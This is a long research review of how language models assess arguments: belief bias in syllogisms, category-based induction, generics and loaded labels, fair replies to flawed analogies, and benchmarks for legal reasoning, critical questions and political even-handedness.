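Scores on other exams are lower. *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) drew questions from several tests, including the Chinese civil service exam. Seven models from 2025 scored 83% to 91% on analogical questions but 52% to 73% on syllogisms, which are short arguments with two premises, like the one about cats and dogs. Even the lowest syllogism scores are well above the 20% expected from guessing among five options, though Liu and colleagues call them "near-random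 on 5-option questions".

High scores on flaw-matching questions don't show that a model can avoid flagging sound arguments as flawed. The wording of these questions presupposes a flaw, so the model never has to judge whether there is one.

### Whether believable conclusions mislead models

People often judge whether an argument is valid by whether they believe its conclusion. In 1983 the psychologist Jonathan Evans and colleagues showed that people tend to accept invalid syllogisms when the conclusions are believable. In 2022 Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues reported similar "content effects" in large language models. *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2023) found that Google's PaLM 2 models rarely answered "nothing follows", although this is the right answer for 37 of the 64 types of syllogism. The two largest models beat people's average accuracy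 only on the other 27 types.

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) measured content effects in ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Its 1,280 syllogisms put different content into the same forms. For example, "All labradors are canines; all labradors are dogs; so some dogs are canines" has the same valid form as "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats", but only the first has a believable conclusion. The table shows how often two of the models judged validity correctly.

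| | Qwen2.5-32B, direct answer | Qwen2.5-32B, step by step | Qwen3-14B, direct answer | Qwen3-14B, step by step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valid, believable | 100% | 98.7% | 97.3% | 95.3% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 60.9% | 93.1% | 60.9% | 92.5% |
| Invalid, believable | 67.5% | 86.6% | 90.8% | 99.1% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 98.0% | 100% | 97.1% | 99.9% |
| Content effect, in points | 34.8 | 9.6 | 21.3 | under 2 |

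The content effect is the average of two gaps in accuracy:

content effect = ½ [(valid believable − valid unbelievable) + (invalid unbelievable − invalid believable)]

Qwen2.5's direct answers show gaps of 39.1 and 30.5 points. It accepted about a third of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions and rejected 39% of the valid ones with unbelievable conclusions. Qwen3 mostly made only the second mistake. Reasoning step by step greatly reduced the effect of believability in both models, and significantly reduced it across all ten models.

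Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for a cause in the models' activations. They found one direction that separates "valid" from "invalid" and another that separates "true" from "false". The two directions were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. Adding the "true" direction to a model's activations could change its verdict from invalid to valid. Models in which the two directions were more alike also had larger content effects. So the models seem partly to confuse a valid argument with a true conclusion.

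Other recent work suggests that the problem persists but varies with the test. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) reports significant belief bias in most of the models it covers. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a contest with 960 syllogisms, in which a system scores lower if believability affects its answers. By contrast, *LogicSkills* (2026) found that models judged validity about equally well in English (83.0%) and in a language of invented words (84.4%). This is limited evidence against content effects, because removing familiar content is different from making a conclusion believable or absurd.

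### Writing a parallel

Choosing a parallel from a list is easier than writing one. LogicSkills tests a related skill by asking models for a countermodel, a made-up situation in which an argument's premises are true and its conclusion is false. Of 2,020 wrong answers, 73% were well formed but failed to refute the argument, typically because they made at least one premise false. The answers were formal structures rather than everyday arguments, so the result is only indirect evidence of how well models would write parallels in a debate.

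An everyday parallel would also fail if it had a false premise, as in Govier's Sherlock Holmes example, and content effects could stop a model judge from noticing. Suppose a debater attacks the sound argument about labradors with the parallel one about cats. The forms match, but the absurd conclusion comes from the false premise that all canines are cats. When answering directly, both Qwen models called 39% of valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions invalid, so they might well attribute the absurdity to the form and reject the sound argument too. A judge that first checked whether the parallel's premises were true would be less likely to make this mistake.

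## Arguments from category membership

The syllogisms about labradors and cats began with "all", so their premises either guaranteed the conclusion or didn't. Everyday arguments about categories are looser. One kind extends a property from one member of a category to the rest, as when someone hears that robins have a certain kind of bone and concludes that all birds have it. Another kind applies people's judgement of typical cases to an unusual one, as when someone hears that taxation is theft and concludes that taxation is wrong. Researchers have tested language models on the first kind since at least 2021, but there is hardly any evidence on how models handle the second.

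### Which examples people find convincing

Psychologists call arguments like the robin one category-based induction. They usually ask about an unfamiliar property, such as having sesamoid bones, or simply "property P", so that nobody can answer from memory. *Category-based induction* (Osherson, Wilkie and colleagues, 1990) describes 13 patterns in which arguments people find strong. Four of these patterns matter most here.

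| Effect | Stronger | Weaker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity | Robins and blue jays have P, so sparrows do | Robins and blue jays have P, so geese do |
| Typicality | Robins have P, so all birds do | Penguins have P, so all birds do |
| Diversity | Hippos and hamsters have P, so all mammals do | Hippos and rhinos have P, so all mammals do |
| Non-monotonicity | Flies have P, so bees do | Flies and orangutans have P, so bees do |

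Non-monotonicity, in which an extra example weakens an argument, is surprising because extra examples usually help. If sparrows and eagles have property P, learning that hawks have it too makes it more believable that all birds do. But if we know only that flies have P, this suggests that P is something insects have. Learning that orangutans also have P undermines that idea and gives us less reason to expect P in bees.

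Osherson and colleagues explained all these effects with the similarity-coverage model. For a conclusion about a single kind of thing, c, the formula is

strength = α × (similarity of c to the closest premise) + (1 − α) × coverage

Coverage is the similarity of each member of a category C to its closest premise, averaged over all members. C is the smallest category that includes everything the argument mentions, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. For a conclusion about a whole category, such as "all birds", strength is just coverage.

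Suppose that there are only three insects and three other animals, with the invented similarities below, and that α is 0.5.

| Similarity to the closest premise | Flies have P | Flies and orangutans have P |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fly | 1 | 1 |
| Bee | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Beetle | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Orangutan | outside C | 1 |
| Eagle | outside C | 0.2 |
| Trout | outside C | 0.2 |
| Coverage | 2.4 / 3 = 0.80 | 3.8 / 6 = 0.63 |
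| Strength of "so bees do" | 0.80 | 0.72 |

Adding the orangutan leaves bees as similar to flies as before, but it widens the category C from insects to animals. The two premises cover animals less well than the one premise covered insects.

Diversity works the same way. If similarity is 0.8 between hippos and rhinos, 0.8 between hamsters and mice, and 0.2 between every other pair, then hippos and rhinos cover those four mammals to a degree of 0.6, while hippos and hamsters cover them to a degree of 0.9.

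A model of argument strength based only on similarity leaves out other reasons why two categories might share a property. In *A Relevance Theory of Induction* (2003), Medin and colleagues showed that people find "bananas have P, so monkeys do" stronger than "mice have P, so monkeys do". Mice are far more like monkeys than bananas are, but monkeys eat bananas and could get P from them.

### Early models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

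The first tests on language models examined typicality, or how well an item represents its category. *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (Misra, Ettinger and Rayz, 2021) used 565 items that people had rated for typicality in the 1970s. It measured the probability that models such as GPT-2 and BERT assigned to the word "bird" after "A robin is a", and to "All birds can dax" after "Robins can dax", where "dax" is a made-up word. Both probabilities correlated modestly with typicality (0.24 to 0.41 for the first test and 0.27 to 0.45 for the second). Larger models generally did better at naming the category but no better at extending the new property to it.

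In *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*, Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023) compared people with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 11 of the 1990 effects. They wrote 792 pairs of arguments about mammals, birds and vehicles, and 110 people each judged which argument was stronger in 66 of the pairs. The table shows in how many of the three domains each group significantly preferred the argument the theory predicts they would prefer.

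| Effect | People | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Typicality | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Diversity, conclusion about a whole category | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Diversity, conclusion about one kind | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Non-monotonicity, conclusion about a whole category | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Non-monotonicity, conclusion about one kind | 2 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-3.5 often seemed to respond to the order of the two arguments, although Han and colleagues had found that it showed similarity and typicality effects in earlier work that balanced the order. The scores for GPT-4 come from the best of four prompts, which asked it to write out its reasoning first, and this helped it somewhat.

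It is puzzling that people showed no diversity effect. Han and colleagues suggest that seeing so many different animals and vehicles in one session made the small differences within a pair hard to notice.

On arguments like the one about flies and bees, GPT-4 significantly preferred the wrong argument, by the theory's standard, in all three domains. Its reasoning was that P is more likely in bees if two quite different animals have it. GPT-4 did better when the conclusion was about a whole category, but perhaps for a different reason than people do. When it was asked whether crows and peacocks support a claim about all birds better than crows, peacocks and rabbits do, its answer described the rabbits as irrelevant, whereas people seem to think that the rabbits make the argument worse.

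GPT-4's answer about bees is not clearly a mistake. If a biologist had tested animals at random, finding P in an orangutan as well as a fly would suggest that P is widespread, and bees would be more likely to have it. People seem to assume that a helpful speaker chose the examples to suit the conclusion, and that speaker would have no reason to mention orangutans. Han and colleagues accept that when a model's answers differ from people's, the model may sometimes be reasoning better.

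In an argument, though, someone chose the examples. If a speaker claims that all mammals have P but mentions only lions and tigers, a listener should wonder why both examples are big cats. *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (2025) tests this with numbers. If a program outputs 2, 16 and 4, its rule could be "even numbers", but then it would be a suspicious coincidence that all three are powers of two. When the numbers were 93, 43, 83 and 53, people strongly favoured the narrow rule "ends in 3". GPT-4o did too in one version of the test, while other systems did not.

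In a second experiment, Han and colleagues had 610 people rate arguments one at a time from 0 to 100, with 1,168 arguments in total. GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's nearly as well as the similarity-coverage model's did when the conclusion was about one kind of animal or vehicle. But they didn't correlate with people's at all for arguments from one kind of mammal to all mammals, where GPT-3.5 did better. Han and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback had made GPT-4 less likely to generalise from one or two cases.

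GPT-4's most important weakness for judging arguments appears in a few examples at the end of the study, where the property is familiar. If poodles can bite through wire, German shepherds very probably can too, because poodles are less powerful. The fact that Dobermanns can do it is weaker evidence, but GPT-4 chose the Dobermanns because they are more like German shepherds. It also judged chickens a better guide than tigers to whether hawks gather a lot of food at once, although hawks and tigers both hunt. In all four cases where overall similarity led to the wrong answer, GPT-4 gave that answer. These are single answers from a 2023 model, but they show it neglecting whether a similarity is relevant to the conclusion.

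### What later studies found

Small models from 2024 relied on both category membership and similarity when inferring properties. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, asked four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters questions such as whether corgis are "daxable", given that dogs are. The models answered 79% to 90% of the questions correctly. They were more likely to answer yes when the two things were alike, whether or not one belonged to the other's category, and this explained many of their errors. For example, bees are very similar to birds on one of the measures used, so a model that relies on similarity could wrongly extend a property of birds to bees.

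Models can pick up such categories without anyone teaching them a taxonomy. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) invented eight creatures with made-up names, grouped them only by the properties they shared, and mixed sentences about them into the training text of models with up to 7 billion parameters. When a model learned a new property for one creature, it assigned that property a higher probability for the creature's closest relative than for the others. Without the shared properties, this difference disappeared.

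When trained on the same amount of text, larger models extended properties by category less than smaller models did. They also memorised individual facts faster, which may have made the categories less useful. Today's models are far larger but also train on far more text, so this result doesn't mean they are bad at category-based induction.

Sobotka and colleagues also gave two models with about a billion parameters a prompt that grouped the creatures differently from the models' training. After a handful of examples, the models adopted the prompt's grouping. This is useful when a user wants to correct an outdated classification, but it could also lead a model to accept a misleading one.

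### From "birds fly" to "all birds fly"

Many category arguments start from a generic, a general statement with no "all" or "most" in it, such as "birds fly". Generics allow exceptions, and people can accept a generic without taking a view on how common the property is. They accept "mosquitoes carry malaria" although few mosquitoes do, and reject "Canadians are right-handed" although most Canadians are. So it can be a mistake to infer from a true generic that every member of the category has the property, or even that a particular member does.

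Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, start from an equation that earlier researchers fitted to people's ratings of statements like these:

A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01(P × C)

A is how acceptable the statement is, from −3 to +3. P is how common the property is in the category, from 0 to 100. C is how strongly the property picks out that category, from −3 to +3. Raising P from 20 to 80 adds 3 points to A when C is −1 but only 1.2 points when C is 2. People therefore give less weight to how common a property is when the property is distinctive.

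Twelve models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, weighed the two factors in roughly the same way, though less clearly. Their ratings depended most on whether they judged the statement to be factually true. Some psychologists say people also accept generics about dangerous or striking properties on little evidence. The models recognised which properties were striking, but this had almost no effect on their ratings. This is mildly encouraging about how models might handle category arguments that rely on fear, such as one that starts from "pit bulls attack children".

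Other findings are less encouraging. *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?* (2024) cites earlier work in which BERT-like models inferred "all ducks lay eggs" from "ducks lay eggs", although male ducks don't lay eggs. People sometimes make this mistake too. Abassy and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Peters and others in which language models rated generic statements of scientific findings as more credible and more widely applicable than people did.

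*Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) is the most direct test. It gave 28 models 20 patterns of reasoning with generics. In one pattern, it is reasonable to conclude from "birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird" that Tweety flies, but not after learning that Tweety is a penguin. In another, Quakers are pacifists, Republicans are not, and Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican, so nothing follows about whether he is a pacifist.

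Several leading models handled many of the patterns well, but most of the 28 models either failed to distinguish reasonable conclusions from guaranteed ones or treated generics as universal claims. Step-by-step reasoning, which had helped models with syllogisms, lowered accuracy here by about 11% on average among the models that had scored above 75% without it. The effect varied widely between models.

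### Passing a judgement through a label

"Theft is wrong" is also a generic. The argument "Taxation is theft, so taxation is wrong" therefore has the same form as the argument about Tweety, and taxation might be an exception to "Theft is wrong" just as penguins are an exception to "Birds fly."

The blogger Scott Alexander named this problem the noncentral fallacy in 2012. An arguer puts something in a category whose typical members provoke a strong reaction, then expects the audience to react the same way to it, even though it isn't typical. Alexander's main example is the claim that Martin Luther King was a criminal. King did break laws, so the label is accurate. But people dislike criminals because the typical one is greedy and preys on the innocent, and neither was true of King.

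Walton's argumentation schemes help separate the two steps. In his argument from verbal classification, a thing has feature F, anything with F counts as a G, and so the thing is a G. The critical questions are whether the thing has F, and whether the rule linking F to G rests on a doubtful or biased definition. For taxation, F might be "takes people's money without their consent" and G "theft".

A critic can dispute the label at this step, because theft in the legal sense is unlawful and taxes are lawful. The philosophers Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel go further and argue that people have no prior moral claim to their whole pre-tax income, because the tax system is part of the law that settles who owns what. A libertarian can answer that a state shouldn't be able to excuse itself from theft by writing its own definition of property.

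Alexander's objection applies even if the critic agrees to call taxation theft. Testing the argument means asking which features make typical thefts wrong, and then whether taxation has them.

| What might make a burglary wrong | Does taxation share it? |
| --- | --- |
| The owner did not consent | Yes, at least for taxpayers who object |
| The owner gets nothing back | Usually not, since taxes pay for public services |
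| The owner had no warning and no say | Not where tax laws are public and people can vote |
| People no longer feel safe at home | No |

A libertarian would say that only the first row matters. On this view, a stranger who takes $50 from someone's wallet and mows their lawn in return has still wronged them. If theft is wrong because the owner didn't consent, then taxation is wrong for the same reason, and the argument is not a fallacy. An opponent might point out that courts take money from people who refuse to pay for damage they caused, and few people object. The libertarian could reply that those people lost their claim to the money by causing the damage. Someone could also agree that taxation wrongs the taxpayer and still think its benefits outweigh that wrong, which is the possibility Alexander stresses.

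By this stage the two sides are arguing about consent and public benefit, and could do so without the word "theft". A fair critic should not dismiss the argument just because taxation would be an unusual kind of theft, since an unusual member of a category can still have the feature the argument relies on. Embezzlement is unusual because nobody breaks in and the victim may not notice for years. But the owner still loses money to someone who had no right to it, so "embezzlement is theft, so it is wrong" is a good argument.

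The same test applies to the argument that the state should pay off the national debt because people should pay off their debts. One reason people should pay what they owe is that they promised to, and this applies equally to a state, which should pay each bond when it falls due. Another is that their income will shrink when they retire, so they should try to owe nothing by then, but this doesn't apply to a state because it doesn't retire. The label "debt" therefore supports paying every bond on time but gives much less support to clearing the whole debt.

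### Models and loaded labels

No published experiment appears to have tested whether language models can tell a fair use of a loaded label from an unfair one. Scheme Foils covers eight fallacies, but the noncentral fallacy isn't one of them. Tests of political even-handedness measure whether a model treats opposing sides alike, and a model could do that while misjudging the same kind of argument on both sides.

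The research on generics gives some reason for concern. A model that treated "theft is wrong" as "all theft is wrong" would have to conclude that taxation is wrong once it accepted that taxation is theft. Most of the models Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested had this general kind of trouble, but the test used statements about birds and Quakers, and stronger models have come out since. Sobotka and colleagues' finding that a prompt can change how a model groups things is also suggestive, since calling taxation theft regroups it. But sorting made-up creatures with a billion-parameter model, as they did, is very different from judging a political argument with a frontier model. A model might also have been trained on so many discussions of "taxation is theft" that it could repeat the standard objections without being able to find one for an unfamiliar label.

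An experiment on this would need unfamiliar examples and two comparisons. In the first, a model would judge an argument that uses a label such as "theft" and the same argument with a neutral description instead, such as "taking money without the owner's consent". A different verdict would suggest that the word had influenced the model. The second would keep the label but compare two untypical cases, one that lacks the features that make typical members of the category wrong and one that has them, as embezzlement does. A model that rejected both arguments would be over-flagging, because it would be treating every argument about an untypical member as a fallacy.

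## Writing a fair reply to a flawed analogy

A model that has found the flaw in an analogy still has to explain it to someone who believes the argument. It can be right about the flaw and still explain it badly, for example by attacking a claim the other person never made. Researchers have tested parts of this task, such as whether models cite facts accurately, ask useful questions and write convincing counterarguments, but they have rarely tested whether a reply represents the original argument correctly.

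### Six steps for scoring a reply

The definition of a fair reply breaks down into six steps that a person or a model could mark separately:

1. Restate the argument so that its author would accept the restatement.
2. Grant the similarities that hold.
3. Name a difference between the source and the target.
4. Show why that difference bears on the conclusion.
5. Say how far the analogy still holds.
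6. Do not infer that the conclusion is false just because the argument for it fails.

An unfair reply to the household argument, as applied to the United States, might be: "So you think governments should never borrow. But governments outlive any household. The comparison is nonsense, so the United States will never go bankrupt."

A fair reply might be: "You're saying that constant overspending will bankrupt the United States, as it would a household. Both do borrow when they overspend, and owe interest. But a household goes bankrupt when it can't get the money it owes, and the United States owes dollars, which it can create. Overspending can't force it into bankruptcy in that way, though it could cause inflation. Your warning applies to a country that owes a currency it can't create."

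| Step | Unfair reply | Fair reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restates the argument | No, the arguer didn't say that governments should never borrow | Yes |
| Grants what holds | No | Yes, the borrowing and the interest |
| Names a difference | Yes, governments live longer | Yes, the United States can create dollars |
| Shows why it matters | No | Yes, a household goes bankrupt for lack of money it can't create |
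| Says how far the analogy holds | No, it dismisses the whole comparison | Yes, it holds for countries that owe a currency they can't create |
| Avoids inferring that the conclusion is false | No | Yes |

Adding up the marks would be a poor way to grade replies. A reply that chose an irrelevant difference but did everything else right could score five out of six and still give no reason to doubt the argument. *TRACE* (2026), a method for auditing the reasoning of AI agents, has a similar problem in one part of its scoring, which divides the number of critical questions answered by the number that apply. For an analogy, the question about relevant differences usually matters most. A grader could therefore make steps 1 and 4 required and use the others to rank the replies that pass.

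Someone who doesn't follow step 6 commits the argument from fallacy, the mistake of concluding that a claim is false because an argument for it is bad. For example, "the Earth goes round the sun because a moth goes round a lamp" is a worthless argument, but its conclusion is true.

In the household case, the fact that defeats the analogy is also evidence against the conclusion. The United States can create dollars, which is a reason to think overspending can't force it into bankruptcy, whether or not anyone has compared it to a household. A critic may deny the conclusion for that reason, but not because the comparison failed.

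A test based on these steps should also include sound analogies, where the right reply is to accept the argument. Otherwise, a model that too often calls analogies flawed could still score well.

### Three-step legal arguments

*Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, by Zhang, Gray and colleagues, comes closest to testing whole replies. It tested eight models in May 2025 on sets of three invented cases in American trade-secret law. Each set had a current case and two precedents, one that the plaintiff won and one that the defendant won. Each case was a list of about 12 legal factors.

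The model had to argue both sides, much as HYPO did. For the plaintiff, it cited the precedent that the plaintiff won and listed the factors that precedent shared with the current case. For the defendant, it distinguished that precedent and cited the other one as a counterexample. It then distinguished the counterexample for the plaintiff.

Each of the three conditions had 30 sets of cases. The precedents came in the expected order in the standard condition and in the opposite order in the swapped condition, where the model had to work out which precedent helped which side. In the last condition, the current case shared no factor with either precedent. The prompt's instructions were to write a set phrase and stop if the model found no common factors.

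GPT-4.1 listed the factors that each argument attributed to each case, and the researchers compared its lists with the real ones. They calculated two scores:

accuracy = 1 − (factors wrongly attributed to a case / all factors in the three cases)

factors used = factors correctly attributed to a case / all factors in the three cases

| Model | Accuracy, standard | Factors used, standard | Factors used, swapped | Correctly stopped |
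| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 99.6% | 85.2% | 76.6% | 26 of 30 (86.67%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 96.4% | 77.5% | 74.6% | 1 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 70B | 91.4% | 72.6% | 69.6% | 7 of 30 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 96.5% | 69.5% | 63.8% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3 8B | 92.4% | 64.6% | 61.4% | 0 of 30 |
| QwQ-32B | 91.7% | 61.4% | 52.5% | 17 of 30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 97.0% | 54.0% | 51.4% | 15 of 30 |
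| GPT-4o mini | 97.0% | 42.5% | 49.6% | 0 of 30 |

The models rarely invented facts, but the accuracy score slightly overstates their accuracy. It divides the errors by all the factors in the cases, so a model that mentions few factors has few chances to make errors. Dividing by the factors that each model cited gives an error rate of about 0.4% for GPT-4o, 7% for GPT-4o mini and 12% for QwQ-32B. In one of its few errors, GPT-4o said that a precedent included the defendant's knowledge that the information was confidential, but that factor wasn't in the precedent.

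The scores for factors used are harder to interpret. A model scores higher for mentioning every factor, although a good advocate leaves out the ones that don't help. Most of the models also had a limit of 500 tokens per answer, which may have discouraged long lists, though Zhang and colleagues found it sufficient. Still, some omissions clearly weakened the argument. In its final step for the plaintiff, Llama 3 8B needed to distinguish the current case from the counterexample, but it didn't mention that only the plaintiff in the current case had restricted disclosures by outsiders.

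The most worrying results are in the last column, where three models never stopped when they should have, and Llama 3 70B, second only to GPT-4o at using factors, stopped once. DeepSeek's model wrote in its reasoning that it should stop if the cases had nothing in common, then listed two factors as shared by the current case and a precedent. GPT-4o's failures were milder. In one, it argued for the plaintiff from facts that were really in the current case, which might be reasonable but isn't an analogy.

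The prompt may have contributed to these failures, because it described the full three-step argument and so gave the models a pattern to fill in. But the task was easy in one respect, because the cases had no factors in common. A typical false analogy has real similarities that don't support its conclusion, and a model that can't refrain from making an analogy between cases with nothing in common seems unlikely to handle those similarities reliably.

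All eight models are old for December 2026, and nobody appears to have published a rerun on newer ones. A related test, *Commit or Abstain?* (October 2026), uses excerpts from real court opinions and asks which of several legal rulings a court was citing. In 1,670 of its 5,314 questions, the right ruling is missing and the correct answer is "none of these". But because "none of these" is a listed option, choosing it is different from deciding not to write an argument.

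### Asking critical questions

Before replying to an analogy, a critic can ask what would have to be true for it to work. *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025) gives the example of someone who went without sunscreen yesterday, came to no harm, and concludes that a friend doesn't need any today. Good questions include whether the weather will be similar, whether the two people have similar skin, and whether the speaker has ever needed sunscreen on a day like today.

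They collected 220 passages from political debates, a radio programme and online discussions, along with about 5,000 questions about them. Journalists and fact-checkers labelled each question useful if its answer could challenge an argument in the passage, unhelpful if it was valid but unlikely to do so, and invalid if it was, for example, off-topic or too general. Eleven models then wrote three questions for each of 34 test passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average of 57% of its questions rated useful across three automatic scoring methods. GPT-4o and o4-mini both scored 54%. These figures are probably a little low because the scoring methods missed some useful questions.

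Many useful questions were also generic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often asked what evidence supported a particular claim. That question is fair to ask of almost any argument, but it wouldn't expose the flaw in the household argument, because the similarities it states are all true.

*Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 contest between thirteen teams on the same 34 passages. The winning system used GPT-4o to write eight questions per passage, half of them tied to argumentation schemes, and then choose the best three. People judged 69 of its 102 questions (67.6%) useful, compared with 52.9% for the better of two simple baselines. Three of the top four teams said argumentation schemes helped, but others found no benefit, and questions based on schemes tended to be less varied.

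Some errors misrepresented the speaker. In one passage, Hillary Clinton says she opposed an agreement, which she doesn't name, once she saw its terms, and many systems made up which agreement she meant. In another, the debate moderator Lester Holt challenges Donald Trump, and many systems wrote questions that also challenged Trump, although the task was to challenge Holt. To prevent this, one team hid the speakers' names, extracted the main points and wrote questions from those points alone. Its questions about Holt's passages avoided the mistake, but the team came last overall with 38.2%. Extracting the main points may have removed details that useful questions need.

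The benchmark results also suggest caution about using a model to grade replies. Calvo Figueras and Agerri measured agreement with human labels on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they asked models directly whether a question was useful, agreement never exceeded 0.1. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched each new question to one that people had already labelled, agreement reached 0.41 with a large set of labelled questions. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Still, the result suggests giving a grader of analogies a prepared list of the differences that matter, so that it doesn't have to judge relevance by itself.

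### Counterarguments and straw men

Most research on counterarguments measures whether they are convincing and on topic. In *Dynamic Knowledge Integration for Evidence-Driven Counter-Argument Generation with Large Language Models* (2025), Yeginbergen, Oronoz and Agerri had people and models rate three-sentence replies on opposition, relatedness, specificity, factuality and persuasiveness. Ajjour and colleagues had three people rate how argumentative and relevant replies were and how well they countered the original. None of these criteria directly measures whether the reply states the other side's argument correctly, so a persuasive attack on an exaggerated version of the argument could score well on most of them.

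Yeginbergen and colleagues compared two models, Command R+ and Mistral-7B, with and without web search results. Search results generally improved the replies, and human raters ranked all four systems above the counterarguments in the original dataset. Those counterarguments were Reddit posts that Llama 3.1 had summarised and the researchers had edited down to three sentences, so the ranking doesn't show that the models argued better than people.

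On highly controversial topics, the models often began by acknowledging the other person's position, even when the prompt told them not to. Raters preferred these replies to ones that went straight to the facts. This is mildly encouraging for step 2, since it suggests that conceding something doesn't have to make a reply less convincing. But acknowledging that someone has a view is easier than identifying which similarities in their analogy hold.

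An accurate description of the type of claim can help a model write a better reply. In *Utilising Large Language Models for Generating Effective Counter Arguments to Anti-Vaccine Tweets* (2025), GPT-4o compared pairs of replies to 100 tweets. It chose the reply written with a description of the tweet's type of claim in 55.5% of its votes, chose the reply written without one in 24.5%, and rated the two equal in the rest. But human raters often preferred the reply written without the description when the description fitted the tweet poorly. A model that wrongly classified the household argument as a claim that all borrowing is bad would have the same problem.

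A straw man is a reply that attacks a distorted version of an argument. *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) includes a prompt instructing small models to write one by restating the opposing argument in simplified or exaggerated terms, refuting that version, and suggesting that the refutation also covers the original. The last step matters because a critic may simplify an argument for clarity and claim to refute only the simplified version. No published study appears to measure how often models distort analogies without being asked to.

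Instructions to win could make distortion more likely. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses a debate prompt that makes winning "the primary objective" and forbids each model to concede its assigned statement. A model could obey and still grant that households and states both pay interest, since this doesn't concede the statement. But the instructions don't reward it for doing so.

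Models may also struggle to recognise valid counterarguments without changing their basic position, as they did in earlier research cited by *Toward Reasonable Parrots* (2025). A model with this weakness might refuse to grant any similarity in a flawed analogy, or grant one and then drop a good objection.

A critic also has to choose what to attack. A rebuttal, in the usual sense, gives evidence that a claim is false, while an undercutter attacks the link between the premises and the conclusion. A reply to a false analogy is normally an undercutter, because the premises may all be true. In *Benchmarking Argumentative Behaviour of LLMs*, Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak (2026) counted both kinds in 97 American presidential debate exchanges in which one candidate attacked another's character. They also counted attacks on a premise as rebuttals.

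| Who replied | Rebuttal | Undercutter | Attack on the opponent's character |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The real candidates | 59% | 9% | 32% |
| Five models as generic debaters, average | 67% | 18% | 15% |
| The same models playing the candidates, average | 76% | 7% | 17% |

As generic debaters, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1 mini used undercutters in 27% of replies, and Grok 4.1 used them in only 5%. Telling the models to play a particular candidate reduced the average from 18% to 7%. The kind of argument may also affect how often models use them. Denying a false accusation is a natural way to answer a character attack, so these figures don't show that models would neglect undercutters when answering an analogy.

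### The symmetry test

A model might reply fairly to arguments from one political side and unfairly to arguments from the other. To check for this, a tester can write two arguments with the same flaw and opposite political conclusions, give them to the model in separate conversations, and score both replies on the six steps.

The household analogy provides a pair:

- A household that keeps overspending goes bankrupt unless it spends less. The United States is like a household, so it will go bankrupt unless it cuts welfare.
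- A household that keeps overspending goes bankrupt unless it earns more. The United States is like a household, so it will go bankrupt unless it raises taxes on the rich.

Both arguments leave out the power to create dollars. If a model points this out to the person who wants to cut welfare, but tells the person who wants higher taxes only that economists disagree, it has treated the same flaw differently. One pair of replies proves little, because a model's replies vary from run to run. A test would need many topics and several replies to each argument.

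The test would also have to report how good the replies were, not just how much they differed in quality, because a model that distorted both arguments equally would show no political bias. Adding pairs of sound arguments would reveal whether a model treats both sides alike only because it rejects every analogy.

*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (November 2026) comes close to this design. One model plays a user with a fixed political position and three permitted arguments. The researchers vary the user's apparent competence and rhetorical style, then record the tested model's position and whether it challenges the user's. A reply can count as a challenge even if it grants some common ground, which fits a fair reply. But these labels show whether the model resisted the arguments, not whether its reasons for resisting were good.

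### What the laboratories measure

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published tests of political bias. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that gives a model two requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives, such as one about Democratic health-care policies and one about Republican ones. The test's 1,350 pairs of prompts cover 150 topics and include requests for essays, stories, jokes and evaluations of evidence.

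Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. For even-handedness, it checked whether the two answers were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It also recorded whether answers acknowledged opposing views and whether the model being tested refused to help.

| Model | Even-handedness |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
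| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The small differences among the top four mean little. The setups also differed. GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt (the standing instructions a model gets before a conversation), while the Claude models had one with instructions to be even-handed. Anthropic later reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Sonnet 4.5 was grading its own answers as well as its competitors', so Anthropic repeated part of the grading with other models. GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5's verdicts on even-handedness 92% of the time, while people in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* suggests that where the two models disagreed, Claude may have put more weight on whether the answers matched in substance and quality of presentation.

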